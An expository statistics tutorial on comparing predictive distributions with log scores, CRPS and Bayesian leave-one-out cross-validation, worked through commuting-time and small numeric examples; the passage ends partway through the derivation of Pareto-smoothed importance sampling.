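# Comparing predictive distributions with leave-one-out log predictive density and quantile-quantile calibration checks

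## Predictive distributions, densities and quantiles

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unseen observation. Weather services, central banks and financial risk managers use predictive distributions when a single best guess would hide too much of the uncertainty. To make one, a forecaster usually chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal, the Student-t or the gamma, and fits it to past data. Several families often look reasonable for the same data but can give very different probabilities to rare values. Statisticians compare the resulting forecasts with two tools. The leave-one-out log predictive density is a score based on predicting each observation from all the others and taking the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. A quantile-quantile check compares the quantiles of the forecast with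 those of the data.

### One commute: density, cumulative distribution function, quantile

A commute might last 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 10 minutes. Someone with a train to catch needs to know more than the average. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Time Reliability* gives the example of a trip that usually takes 20 minutes, for which a driver should allow 28 to arrive on time 95 percent of the time. The same guide reports that when Minnesota's transport department switched off the signals that meter cars onto the freeways of Minneapolis–St. Paul in 2000, average travel times worsened by 22 percent and the reliability of travel times worsened by 91 percent. The change in the average greatly understated how much worse the bad days became.

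Suppose the forecaster has a whole distribution for the commute, a gamma distribution with the mean of 30 and standard deviation of 10 given above. A gamma distribution allows only positive values.

Its density describes how thickly the probability lies around each value. A density is not itself a probability. Time is continuous, so the chance of a trip of exactly 30 minutes, down to the last fraction of a second, is zero, and only intervals have a chance above zero. That chance is the area under the density curve $f$, as in NIST's *Related Distributions*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook:

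$$\Pr[a \le X \le b] = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx .$$

The area under the whole curve is 1. For the commute, $f(30)$ is 0.0395 per minute. Multiplying this density by a width of one minute gives a chance of about 4 percent that a trip takes between 29.5 and 30.5 minutes. At 60 minutes the density is 0.00125 per minute, about thirty times lower.

The value of a density depends on the unit of measurement. If the same journeys are measured in hours, the density at half an hour becomes 0.0395 × 60 = 2.37 per hour. The forecast has not changed, because a one-minute interval is now 1/60 of a unit wide and its chance is still 4 percent. A density can exceed 1 whenever a distribution puts most of its probability into less than one unit. In 2003 a user of the statistical language R asked its mailing list about a possible bug, because a student had noticed that the peak of the normal density passed 1 when the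 standard deviation fell from 0.4 to 0.39. Bates (2003), in *dnorm() lead to a probability >1*, replied that the function returns a density. (At a standard deviation of 0.01 the peak is 39.9.) Switching from minutes to hours adds log 60, about 4.1, to the log score of every journey under every forecast. The difference between two forecasts of the same data stays the same, but a single score means little on its own.

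The cumulative distribution function, $F(x)$, is the probability of a value no larger than $x$. For the commute, $F(30)$ is 0.544 and $F(40)$ is 0.845, so the chance of a trip between 30 and 40 minutes is the difference, 0.301. The density is the slope of $F$.

A quantile is the value that an outcome falls below with a given probability. The median, or 0.5 quantile, of the commute time is 28.9 minutes, and the 0.95 quantile is 48.1 minutes. Someone who allows 48 minutes will be late about one working day in twenty.

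### When the parameters are unknown

So far the mean and the standard deviation have simply been given. In practice a forecaster learns them from data and remains somewhat unsure of them. Bayesian statistics expresses the remaining uncertainty as a posterior distribution, which attaches a probability to each parameter value in the light of the data. The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecast over those values. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $y$ for the data and $\tilde y$ for a new observation,

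$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta .$$

A forecast based on a single best estimate tends to be too narrow. Suppose a few logged journeys leave three plausible values for the average, 25, 30 and 35 minutes, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, and that journeys vary normally around the average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The chance of a trip longer than 50 minutes is then 0.6, 2.3 or 6.7 percent, depending on which average is right. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 3.0 percent, whereas using only the most probable average gives 2.3 percent. The weighted figure is higher because an average of 35 raises the chance of a long trip more than an average of 25 lowers it. Real models have too many possible parameter values to list, so software draws a few thousand from the posterior, computes the density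 of an observation under each draw and takes the mean. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) describes this method.

Even after averaging, scoring a model on the same journeys used to fit it gives too high a score, because the fitted parameters have already adapted to the random variation in that sample. The textbook chapter *Cross-validation* describes this as using the data twice. Gelman and colleagues point out that it happens even when the chosen family contains the true process. The problem gets worse as the model becomes more flexible.

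The skew normal distribution has one more parameter than the normal and becomes the normal when that parameter is 0. Its best fit to any data set therefore scores at least as well as the normal's, whether or not journey times are really skewed, so comparing the two on the data used to fit them can never favor the normal. In an extreme case, a distribution made up of one very narrow spike at each recorded journey time can score arbitrarily high on those journeys, because densities have no upper limit, but it would be worthless for predicting tomorrow's commute. Statisticians call this overfitting. Akaike's information criterion, an old remedy, in effect subtracts one from the total log score for each fitted parameter. Gelman and colleagues warn that corrections of this kind are right at best on average, not in any particular case. Leave-one-out instead scores each observation with a forecast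 fitted to the other observations.

### Four forms with the same mean and spread

Now keep the mean at 30 minutes and the standard deviation at 10, and change only the form.

The normal is the familiar symmetric bell. The Student-t is symmetric too, with a taller and narrower middle and longer tails. One can build it by dividing a normal variable by a random scale, so that most days are calm and a few are wild. A parameter known as the degrees of freedom sets how heavy the tails are (lower is heavier), and here it is 4. The skew normal is a bell that leans to one side. Its density is

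$$f(y) = \frac{2}{\omega}\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(\alpha z), \qquad z = \frac{y-\xi}{\omega},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal, $\xi$ sets the location and $\omega$ the scale. The factor $\Phi(\alpha z)$ shrinks one side of the bell and leaves the other almost alone. The gamma starts at zero, climbs quickly and trails off to the right.

Skewness measures this lopsidedness and is positive when the longer tail points towards high values. It is 0 for the normal and this Student-t, and 0.67 for both the skew normal with $\alpha = 3$ and the gamma with this mean and spread. Tail weight is a separate property that describes how slowly values become less likely far from the center. The table gives the journey times, in minutes, that the commuter would exceed on one day in 40, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

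| Form | 1 day in 40 | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.6 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 49.6 | 80.7 | 122.2 |
| Skew normal, $\alpha = 3$ | 52.7 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Gamma | 52.5 | 70.5 | 82.0 |

The first two rows agree exactly at 1 day in 40 but are almost an hour apart at 1 in 10,000. Shaw (2011), in *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations*, makes the same comparison in standard deviations. Both forms give 1.96 at 1 in 40, but at 1 in 10,000 the normal gives 3.72 and the other form gives 9.22. Shaw warns that a casual look at short stretches of data could make the normal seem adequate or even cautious. A year of commuting is about 250 journeys, which provide almost no direct evidence about the 1-in-1,000 day, so any estimate for that day depends mostly on the choice of form.

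The lower tail also matters. Under the normal, one journey in 741 would take negative time, and under the Student-t about one in 150. The Student-t's heavier tails make very slow journeys more realistic but also make negative times more likely. The skew normal cuts the probability of a negative time to a few in a million, and the gamma cuts it to zero.

A well-known case of a normal forecast failing in the tail comes from finance. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs attributed a hedge fund's losses to "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that if losses were normal, a loss of 2 standard deviations would come on one trading day in 44, a loss of 5 on one day in about 13,900 years, and a loss of 25 on one day in roughly $10^{135}$ years. Under a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom,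 the last figure drops to something like 2,000 years, which is still far too long to explain several such days in a row. Presumably the standard deviation in the bank's models was also badly out of date, and choosing a different distributional form would not fix that.

Nazemi, Labbe and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks*, modeled how long trains in Montréal take to reach later stations after a disruption. These trips have a minimum duration, set by speed limits and the time doors need, but no maximum. A first model with normal errors left skewed, heavy-tailed residuals. The team then tried a skew normal and a skewed Student-t on some 19,000 journeys along one line. The Student-t's estimated degrees of freedom were about 2.7, not far above 2, the point at which the standard deviation becomes infinite. The skewed Student-t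 also had narrower prediction intervals, because the skew normal could account for a few very late trains only by widening its forecast for every train. The wrong tail weight can therefore worsen forecasts for ordinary days as well as rare ones.

In *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability*, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) chose the gamma distribution because road travel times are positive and skewed to the right. They acknowledge that no family performed best everywhere in earlier comparisons of the gamma, the lognormal and other distributions.

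### Calibration and sharpness

One requirement for a good forecast is calibration. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events to which it gives probability $p$ happen with relative frequency $p$. For example, the commuter exceeds a calibrated 0.95 quantile for the commute on 5 percent of days. Sokolov and Soyer found that, on 8 miles of the I-55 in Chicago, methods that treated road segments as independent produced 90 percent intervals that contained the actual travel time only 34 to 37 percent of the time. Their own model's 90 percent intervals contained it 95.4 percent of the time, so they were far better calibrated, though a little too wide.

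The other requirement is sharpness, or how concentrated the forecasts are, which depends on the forecasts alone. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show why calibration is not enough. At each of 10,000 steps, the simulation drew a "state of the world" from a standard normal, and then drew the outcome from a normal centered on that state with variance 1. One forecaster knew the state and issued the correct distribution. Another ignored it and issued the long-run distribution every time, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, and a standard check, the histogram of probability integral transforms, did not distinguish them. But the second forecaster's intervals were 41 percent wider. The paper proposes making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

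Someone who has fitted all four forms to a log of real commutes then needs to know which form best predicts new journeys and how that form is still wrong. Even the best of the four is a simplification, and it may predict journeys that are too short on the worst days or allow for delays that never happen.

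## The log score: what the mathematics proves

When a forecast has density $p$ and the outcome is $y$, the log score is the natural logarithm $\log p(y)$, and higher is better. In the commuting example, the gamma and normal forecasts score almost the same for a 30-minute journey (−3.23 and −3.22), but the gamma scores higher for a 60-minute journey (−6.69 against −7.72). To compare the two forms, the forecaster adds up the scores over many journeys. Some authors, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front and look for the lowest total.

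### The true distribution has the highest expected score

Suppose the outcomes really come from a density $q$ and the forecaster issues $p$. The proof that $q$ would have scored better needs one fact about logarithms: $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Put $x = p(y)/q(y)$ and average over outcomes drawn from $q$:

$$E_q[\log p(Y)] - E_q[\log q(Y)] = \int q \log\frac{p}{q}\,dy \;\le\; \int q\left(\frac{p}{q} - 1\right)dy \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

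(The integrals run over the values where $q$ is positive. The last step holds because $p$ can have at most a total probability of 1 there.) Equality requires $p = q$ throughout. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The amount by which $p$ falls short is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy .$$

If journey times follow the gamma distribution, a normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation loses an average of 0.038 per journey, or about 9.5 over a year of 250 journeys. The divergence depends on which distribution is the true one. If journey times were truly normal, a few would be negative, and the gamma's expected loss would be infinite because it gives negative times a density of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

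The density itself, without the logarithm, is not a proper score. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, the correct forecast scores 0.282 on average, while a uniform forecast between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.383, even though 62 percent of outcomes fall where the uniform forecast has zero density. A forecaster can therefore raise their expected score by overstating their certainty.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how much taking the logarithm matters, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a normal distribution centered on the average of five runs of a weather model, with a standard deviation equal to the spread of the runs times an inflation factor. The runs agreed too closely. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread, so a sensible factor had to be above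 1. The log score was highest at a factor of 2.41, while the plain density was highest at 0.05, which gives a forecast with almost no uncertainty.

Usually none of the candidates is exactly right. The candidate with the highest expected log score is still the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution $q$, even if that divergence is large. Computing the expectation requires knowing $q$, so the forecaster has to estimate it from scores on real observations.

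### What a difference of 1 means

A difference in log score is the logarithm of a ratio of densities. The gamma led by 1.04 on the 60-minute journey because its density there was 2.8 times the normal's. If one forecast's total is higher by 1, it gave the whole data set $e \approx 2.7$ times the density that the other did. Someone who began with even odds on the two forecasts, and was sure that one of them was right, would then have odds of 73 to 27 in favor of the higher-scoring one. The commuter's difference of 9.5 corresponds to a density ratio of more than 13,000.

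Gneiting and Raftery point out that for two forecasts fixed before the data arrive, the difference in log score is the log of the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of evidence for one model over another. I. J. Good, who proposed the log score in 1952, called the log Bayes factor the weight of evidence. When the forecaster has to learn parameters from the same data, the Bayes factor corresponds to predicting each observation from the ones before it, starting from the prior alone, whereas leave-one-out predicts each observation from all the others. A difference in elpd_loo is therefore not a log Bayes factor, although it is on the same scale.

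The meaning of a lead in total log score depends on the number of observations. A lead of 1 over 100 observations means that the winning forecast gave the outcomes about 1 percent more density on average.

### Locality and the near miss

The log score depends on the forecast only through its density at the value that occurred. This property is called locality, and under mild conditions the log score is the only strictly proper score that has it. The reason takes a few lines. Let a local score be $s(p(y))$ for some smooth function $s$. If the true density $q$ is to be the best possible forecast, then shifting a little probability from one value $y_1$ to another value $y_2$ must bring no gain. The shift changes the expected score in proportion to

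$$q(y_2)\,s'(q(y_2)) - q(y_1)\,s'(q(y_1)),$$

and this has to be zero for every pair of values and every $q$. So $u\,s'(u)$ must be some constant $a$, which gives $s(u) = a\log u$ plus a constant. (The full theorem also allows an added term that depends on the outcome alone and so affects all forecasts equally.)

Bernardo (1979) proved the theorem in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. He also argued for requiring locality. When we judge a scientist's conclusions, he wrote, "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value" should count.

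Weather forecasters have long objected that the log score gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. For a journey that lasts 40 minutes, one forecast might be uniform between 35 and 45 minutes, while another spreads a tenth of its probability evenly within half a minute of 40 and puts the rest between 70 and 80 minutes. Both have a density of 0.1 at 40, so both score −2.30. Yet the first put all its probability within 5 minutes of the actual time, and a commuter who trusted the second would probably have left home half an hour too early.

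The main score that does take distance into account is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'| ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term on the right is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second takes back part of the charge for the forecast's own spread. Lower is better, and the result is in the units of the data. The first forecast of the 40-minute journey has a CRPS of 0.8 minutes and the second 27 minutes. For a forecast that is a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

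The CRPS is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so in the long run the true distribution scores best under both the CRPS and the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the forecaster has to decide what kind of error matters. Macroeconomists often choose the CRPS. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025), for example, uses it because it gives credit for near misses and is less sensitive to outliers than the log score.

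### One outlier can decide a ranking

Locality would matter less if the logarithm did not fall so steeply near zero. Consider an observation 6 units from the center of two forecasts, a standard normal and a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. Their log scores are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{36}{2} = -18.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\tfrac{3}{8} - \tfrac{5}{2}\log\left(1 + \tfrac{36}{4}\right) = -6.7 .$$

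The normal loses 12.2 on this one observation. It leads by only 0.062 on an observation exactly at the center, so it would need about 197 such observations to make up the loss. Under the CRPS, it would need between five and six. Leave-one-out does not reduce the loss, because the normal that scores the outlier was fitted without it and so did not widen to accommodate it.

There is a good case that a score should behave this way. Under the normal, a value at least 6 units out should occur about twice in a billion observations; under the Student-t, about once in 258. Such a value is therefore very strong evidence against the normal, and a score that barely changed in response would discard that evidence. A score in which many quiet days outweighed a few terrible ones would have served bankers poorly when they met "25-standard deviation moves" in 2007. The argument is especially strong when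 choosing among distributional forms, which may differ mainly in their tails.

One objection to letting an outlier decide the comparison is that it may be a typing error. Even if it is genuine, the form that wins may describe the other observations badly. In the sea-level forecasts, the five weather runs sometimes nearly coincided, which made the forecast much too narrow and any error enormous relative to its spread. The inflation factor with the best log score, 2.41, was a compromise that suited those occasions. Half of the outcomes fell inside the 50 percent intervals at a factor of 1.78, and nine tenths fell inside the 90 percent intervals at 2.11, so 2.41 was too wide by both standards. The factor with the best CRPS, 1.62, was too narrow by both, so the CRPS's lower sensitivity to extremes did not guarantee calibration either.

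Outliers also make the score hard to compute. An observation's predictive density is usually estimated by averaging over posterior draws, and when the observation is far out in the tail, a few draws can dominate the average. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, found that this estimate can then be extremely variable and severely biased, enough to lead to a poor choice of model. They get much more stable results by subtracting the log marginal likelihood of the training data (the log of the data's probability averaged over the prior) from that of all the data.

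The log score is sensitive to outliers, but it can still barely penalize a forecast with the wrong tail. A mixture with 99.9 percent weight on the standard normal and 0.1 percent on the Student-t makes values beyond 6 units about 2,000 times as likely as the standard normal does. If the truth is the pure normal, the mixture's expected log score is worse than the normal's by at most $-\log 0.999$, or about 0.001 per observation, so the expected total difference over 1,000 observations is at most about 1. Waghmare and Ziegel report a general theorem that, for any proper score, under weak conditions, some forecast with the wrong kind of tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

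### Replacing the logarithm in leave-one-out comparison

Could one simply cap the penalty? By Bernardo's theorem, a capped score cannot be both local and strictly proper, so any replacement has to depend on the rest of the forecast too. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, propose a family of such scores for leave-one-out comparison. Bregman divergences are a broad class of measures of the gap between distributions, and KL divergence is one of them. The version they recommend has a parameter $\beta$:

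$$S^{\beta}(p, y) = \frac{p(y)^{\beta - 1}}{\beta - 1} - \frac{1}{\beta}\int p(t)^{\beta}\,dt .$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1, this becomes the log score, apart from a constant. For $\beta$ above 1, the first term cannot fall below zero, however small the density at $y$, which limits how much any one observation can lower the score. The second term keeps the score proper by penalizing concentrated forecasts. At $\beta = 2$, the score is the density $p(y)$ minus half the integral of $p^2$, a term that the improper score described earlier lacked. In the example with the normal and the Student-t, the observation at 6 then counts for about as much as six observations at the center.

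Choi and colleagues use the same score both to fit each model's parameters, in place of the log likelihood, and to judge the prediction of each left-out observation.

Their simulation drew 80 percent of the data from a standard normal and 20 percent from a normal with a standard deviation of 10. One candidate was a normal with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable center. The other was a Student-t with adjustable tails and its center fixed at 3. The log score selected the Student-t more often as the sample grew. Values of $\beta$ as small as 1.05 or 1.1 moved the choice towards the normal, which fits the bulk of the data. Neither choice is clearly correct. About 15 percent of the data lie more than 3 units from zero, compared with 0.3 percent under a standard normal, and a forecaster who cares about those cases might reasonably prefer the log score's choice. A Student-t with a free center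 would presumably have beaten both.

The second test used 85 measurements of how fast the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* grows at different temperatures. The log score favored a curve made of two straight lines over a smooth curve by 16.09, with a standard error of 7.70. The smooth curve scored better at every tested $\beta$ above 1. Three observations made up 21 percent of the total absolute difference between the two models under the log score, and 5.3 percent at $\beta = 2$.

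The third, and most revealing, concerned 625 marks of wear on five shoe soles, from a synthetic version of a forensic database. Two of the four models assumed that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground and gave essentially zero probability to marks anywhere else. One of the 625 marks was off the contact surface, and it gave both models very poor log scores. For every $\beta$ above 1, the model that combined contact with position on the sole ranked first. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence for the robust score, since the contact models described nearly all the marks better. But the log score had also exposed a real mistake, because the models treated as impossible something that happened. Reserving 0.2 percent of the probability for marks off the contact surface would worsen the total log score on the other 624 marks by about 1.2 and remove nearly all of the penalty.

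So a change of ranking as $\beta$ rises is a useful warning that a few observations are driving a comparison, but it does not settle which model to use. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of $\beta$, with the log score as the baseline. They also say that methods for judging the uncertainty of these generalized comparisons are less developed. Another drawback is that the new scores depend on the scale of measurement. With $\beta = 2$, switching from minutes to hours multiplies every score by 60, so the data count 60 times as heavily against the prior in the fitting step. Taking logarithms of the data can even reverse a ranking. The log score has neither problem, provided that the forecaster converts the densities properly.

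### Transformed data: the Jacobian adjustment

The conversion is a common source of error. Ages, incomes and durations are often skewed, and a forecaster may find it easier to fit a normal to their logarithms. The result is a density for log-age, and it is not comparable with a density for age. To convert it, write $Y$ for age and $Z = \log Y$. The chance that $Y$ is at most $y$ equals the chance that $Z$ is at most $\log y$. Taking the slope of both sides with respect to $y$ gives

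$$f_Y(y) = \frac{f_Z(\log y)}{y} .$$

The density for log-age has to be divided by age, $y$, to give a density for age, so the log score falls by $\log y$. The factor $1/y$ is the Jacobian of the transformation. For a general transformation $Z = g(Y)$, the Jacobian is the absolute slope $|g'(y)|$.

For 100 people whose log-ages average 3.4 (a typical age of about 30), leaving out the adjustment raises the total log score by 340. If the log-ages are truly normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the log-scale model scores about −361 on average with the adjustment, and a normal fitted directly to the ages scores about −368, so the log-scale model's real advantage is 7. Without the adjustment, it would score about −21 and its advantage would look like 347. The size of the error does not depend on how good the forecasts are. If the survey had recorded the same ages in months, the error would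 be 588.

The adjustment cancels when both forms describe the same transformed data. For a normal and a Student-t for log-age, it subtracts the same $\log y$ from both scores for each person, so the difference between them is correct with or without it. This follows from a general rule in Waghmare and Ziegel that adding a term that depends only on the outcome does not affect a comparison. The adjustment does not cancel when one form is for age and the other for log-age, or when one is for the logarithm and the other for the square root. It also matters when the forecaster estimates a parameter of the transformation, because the transformation's slope then changes with the fit.

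### Rounded and discrete data

Rounding causes a related problem. Surveys usually record age in whole years. A count model such as the Poisson gives the age 32 a probability, while a gamma gives it a density. The two numbers look alike when age is in years, but the density depends on the unit. Expressed per month, the gamma's density is 12 times smaller and its log score 2.5 lower for every person, while the probability of being 32 doesn't change, so a ranking that mixes probabilities and densities is meaningless.

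Even a comparison between densities alone can go wrong when the data are rounded. A forecaster could move half the probability into spikes a thousandth of a year wide, one at each whole number. This would raise the density at every recorded age about 500-fold and the log score by 6.2 per person, although the forecaster would know no more about anyone's age. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting contest in which the log score encouraged this kind of entry because the quantities being predicted took only certain values. The proof of strict propriety assumes that the outcomes have a density, which rounded outcomes lack.

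Scoring probabilities throughout solves this problem. If 32 means any age from the 32nd birthday up to the 33rd, the score for a continuous form should be $\log[F(33) - F(32)]$, which is comparable to the log of the Poisson's probability for 32. Spikes in the density then give no advantage. The CRPS also avoids the problem, since it uses cumulative probabilities and needs no density.

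## Estimating the score by leave-one-out cross-validation

To choose among fitted models, the forecaster would like to know what log score each would earn on observations that have not happened yet. For a model fitted to $n$ observations $y$, the expected log predictive density, or ELPD, is the average log score on a new observation, summed over as many new observations as there were old ones:

$$\mathrm{ELPD} = \sum_{i=1}^n \int q(\tilde y_i)\,\log p(\tilde y_i \mid y)\,d\tilde y_i .$$

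Here $q$ is again the unknown true density. Scoring the fitted model on its own data gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y),$$

which is too high. Leave-one-out cross-validation replaces each term with the log density that $y_i$ receives when the model is fitted to all the other observations, $y_{-i}$:

$$\mathrm{elpd\_loo} = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) .$$

Each term uses the posterior predictive density of $y_i$ based on the other observations alone.

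These definitions follow Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*. If the observations are independent once the parameters are fixed, the in-sample score cannot be lower than the leave-one-out score at any observation. Bayes' rule says that adding $y_i$ to the data multiplies the posterior by $p(y_i \mid \theta)$ and rescales it. Writing $E_{-i}$ for an average over the posterior without $y_i$,

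$$p(y_i \mid y) = \frac{E_{-i}[\,p(y_i\mid\theta)^2\,]}{E_{-i}[\,p(y_i\mid\theta)\,]} \;\ge\; E_{-i}[\,p(y_i\mid\theta)\,] = p(y_i \mid y_{-i}),$$

because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The gap is largest where the parameters are uncertain and $y_i$ has a strong pull on them.

### Five numbers, worked in full

Suppose we observe the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and model them as normal with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean has a flat prior, which favors no value over any other. We want to know whether $\sigma = 3$ or $\sigma = 4$ predicts better.

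With a flat prior, the forecast after four observations is a normal centered on their average, with variance $\sigma^2(1 + \tfrac14)$. The extra quarter allows for the uncertainty about the mean. The variance is therefore 11.25 for $\sigma = 3$ and 20 for $\sigma = 4$. When 10 is the value left out, the other four average 2.5 and the forecast misses by 7.5, so the log scores are

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi \times 11.25) - \frac{7.5^2}{2 \times 11.25} = -4.629 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12\log(2\pi \times 20) - \frac{7.5^2}{2 \times 20} = -3.823 .$$

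| Value left out | Average of the others | Miss | Log score, $\sigma=3$ | Log score, $\sigma=4$ | Difference (4 minus 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 | −2.754 | −2.768 | −0.014 |
| 2 | 4.50 | −2.50 | −2.407 | −2.573 | −0.166 |
| 3 | 4.25 | −1.25 | −2.199 | −2.456 | −0.257 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | −2.129 | −2.417 | −0.288 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 7.50 | −4.629 | −3.823 | +0.806 |
| Total | | | −14.118 | −14.037 | +0.081 |

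The wider model scores 0.08 higher. The outlier, 10, contributes +0.81 to this difference, while the other four observations all favor $\sigma = 3$ and together contribute −0.73.

Scoring the models on the data used to fit them gives a different ranking. Every forecast is then centered on 4, the average of all five values, with variance $1.2\sigma^2$. The totals are −12.86 for $\sigma = 3$ and −13.28 for $\sigma = 4$, so the narrower model appears to lead by 0.43. Including the value 10 in the fit moves the center towards it, which reduces the forecast error for that value from 7.5 to 6.

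### The standard error of a difference

A lead of 0.08 could easily be an accident of which five values turned up. To judge this, write $d_i$ for the difference between the two models' log scores at observation $i$. The total difference, elpd_diff, is the sum of the $d_i$. If the $d_i$ were independent draws with variance $V$, their sum would have variance $nV$. Estimating $V$ by the sample variance of the differences gives

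$$\mathrm{se\_diff} = \sqrt{n\,V}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (d_i - \bar d)^2 .$$

In the example the average difference $\bar d$ is 0.016, the squared deviations from it add up to 0.825, and $V$ is $0.825/4 = 0.206$. The standard error is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.206} = 1.02$, more than twelve times the lead. The data do not separate the two models. (Nor is the standard error itself reliable with five observations. The $d_i$ are not quite independent, since any two of the forecasts share most of their data, and simulations have measured how much this matters.)

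One could also attach a standard error to each model's total, using the same formula on the scores themselves. This gives 2.32 for $\sigma = 3$ and 1.31 for $\sigma = 4$. Combining them as if they were independent, as the square root of the sum of their squares, would give 2.66 for the difference, which is far too large. For any two totals $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B),$$

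and the covariance is usually large, because an observation that is hard to predict is hard for both models. The value 10 had the worst score under both. Taking the difference at each observation first removes this shared difficulty.

Pairing the scores by journey makes a large difference for the commuting forecasts. If journey times follow the gamma distribution, the gamma forecast's expected total log score over 250 journeys is 9.5 higher than the normal's. Over samples of that size, the gamma's total has a standard error of 11.4 and the normal's has one of 12.9. Treating the two totals as independent gives a standard error of 17.2 for their difference, which makes the lead look like noise. The standard error calculated from the paired differences is 4.4, less than half the lead.

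The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether the separate standard errors overlap. Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models*, the manual of the R package loo, that subtracting one standard error from the other doesn't generally give se_diff. Subtraction works for the five numbers only because both models' scores are linear functions of the same squared miss. The package lists the best model first, with an elpd_diff of 0, and gives every other model a negative elpd_diff with its own paired standard error.

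The differences for individual observations can also show where one model predicts better than another. Vehtari and colleagues (2016) compared two models of whether households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells would be interested in using a neighbor's well. One model used the arsenic level as a predictor and the other used its logarithm. The logarithmic model scored 16.4 higher, with a standard error of 4.4. A plot of the differences showed that this advantage came from 10 to 15 households that had very high arsenic levels but did not want to switch, whose answers the other model predicted badly.

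### This fit, or the average fit

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, distinguish two measures of a model's predictive performance, the ELPD of the model as fitted to the observed data and the average of that ELPD over all the data sets that the same process might have produced. A forecaster about to use a particular fit needs the first, while a researcher comparing methods for general use needs the average.

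Suppose the five numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 4, and the forecaster uses the model with $\sigma = 4$. The sample average of 4 is 1 above the true mean, and the ELPD of this fit is −14.20. A sample with an average of 6, farther from the true mean, would have given an ELPD of −15.24. The average ELPD over all samples of five is −14.48.

Leave-one-out cannot detect that kind of luck here. Adding 2 to all five numbers would move their average from 4 to 6 but leave every miss in the table, and elpd_loo at −14.04, unchanged. The estimate is also slightly pessimistic, because each forecast uses four observations instead of five. Its average over possible samples is −14.58, which is 0.10 below the average ELPD. That bias shrinks as data accumulate. Even then, the luck of the sample still affects the total, but in a model like this one it lowers the total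 by only about half a unit per fitted parameter on average, so it matters mainly when two models have close scores.

### All the predictions from one fit

The five-number example has an exact formula for each leave-one-out forecast. Most models have no such formula, and refitting the model for every observation can be slow. In the 2016 paper, a model of radon levels in 919 Minnesota houses took 93 seconds to fit once and more than 20 hours to refit 919 times. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, or PSIS-LOO, approximated all 919 leave-one-out forecasts from the single fit in less than 5 seconds.

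It starts from the few thousand parameter values, $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^S$, that the software drew from the full posterior. By Bayes' rule, removing observation $i$ divides the posterior by $p(y_i \mid \theta)$. Draws from the full posterior can therefore stand in for draws from the posterior without $y_i$ if each one carries the weight

$$r_i^s = \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid \theta^s)} .$$

A draw that made $y_i$ look likely probably owed some of its place in the posterior to $y_i$, so it counts for less. The weighted average of the densities $p(y_i \mid \theta^s)$ simplifies to

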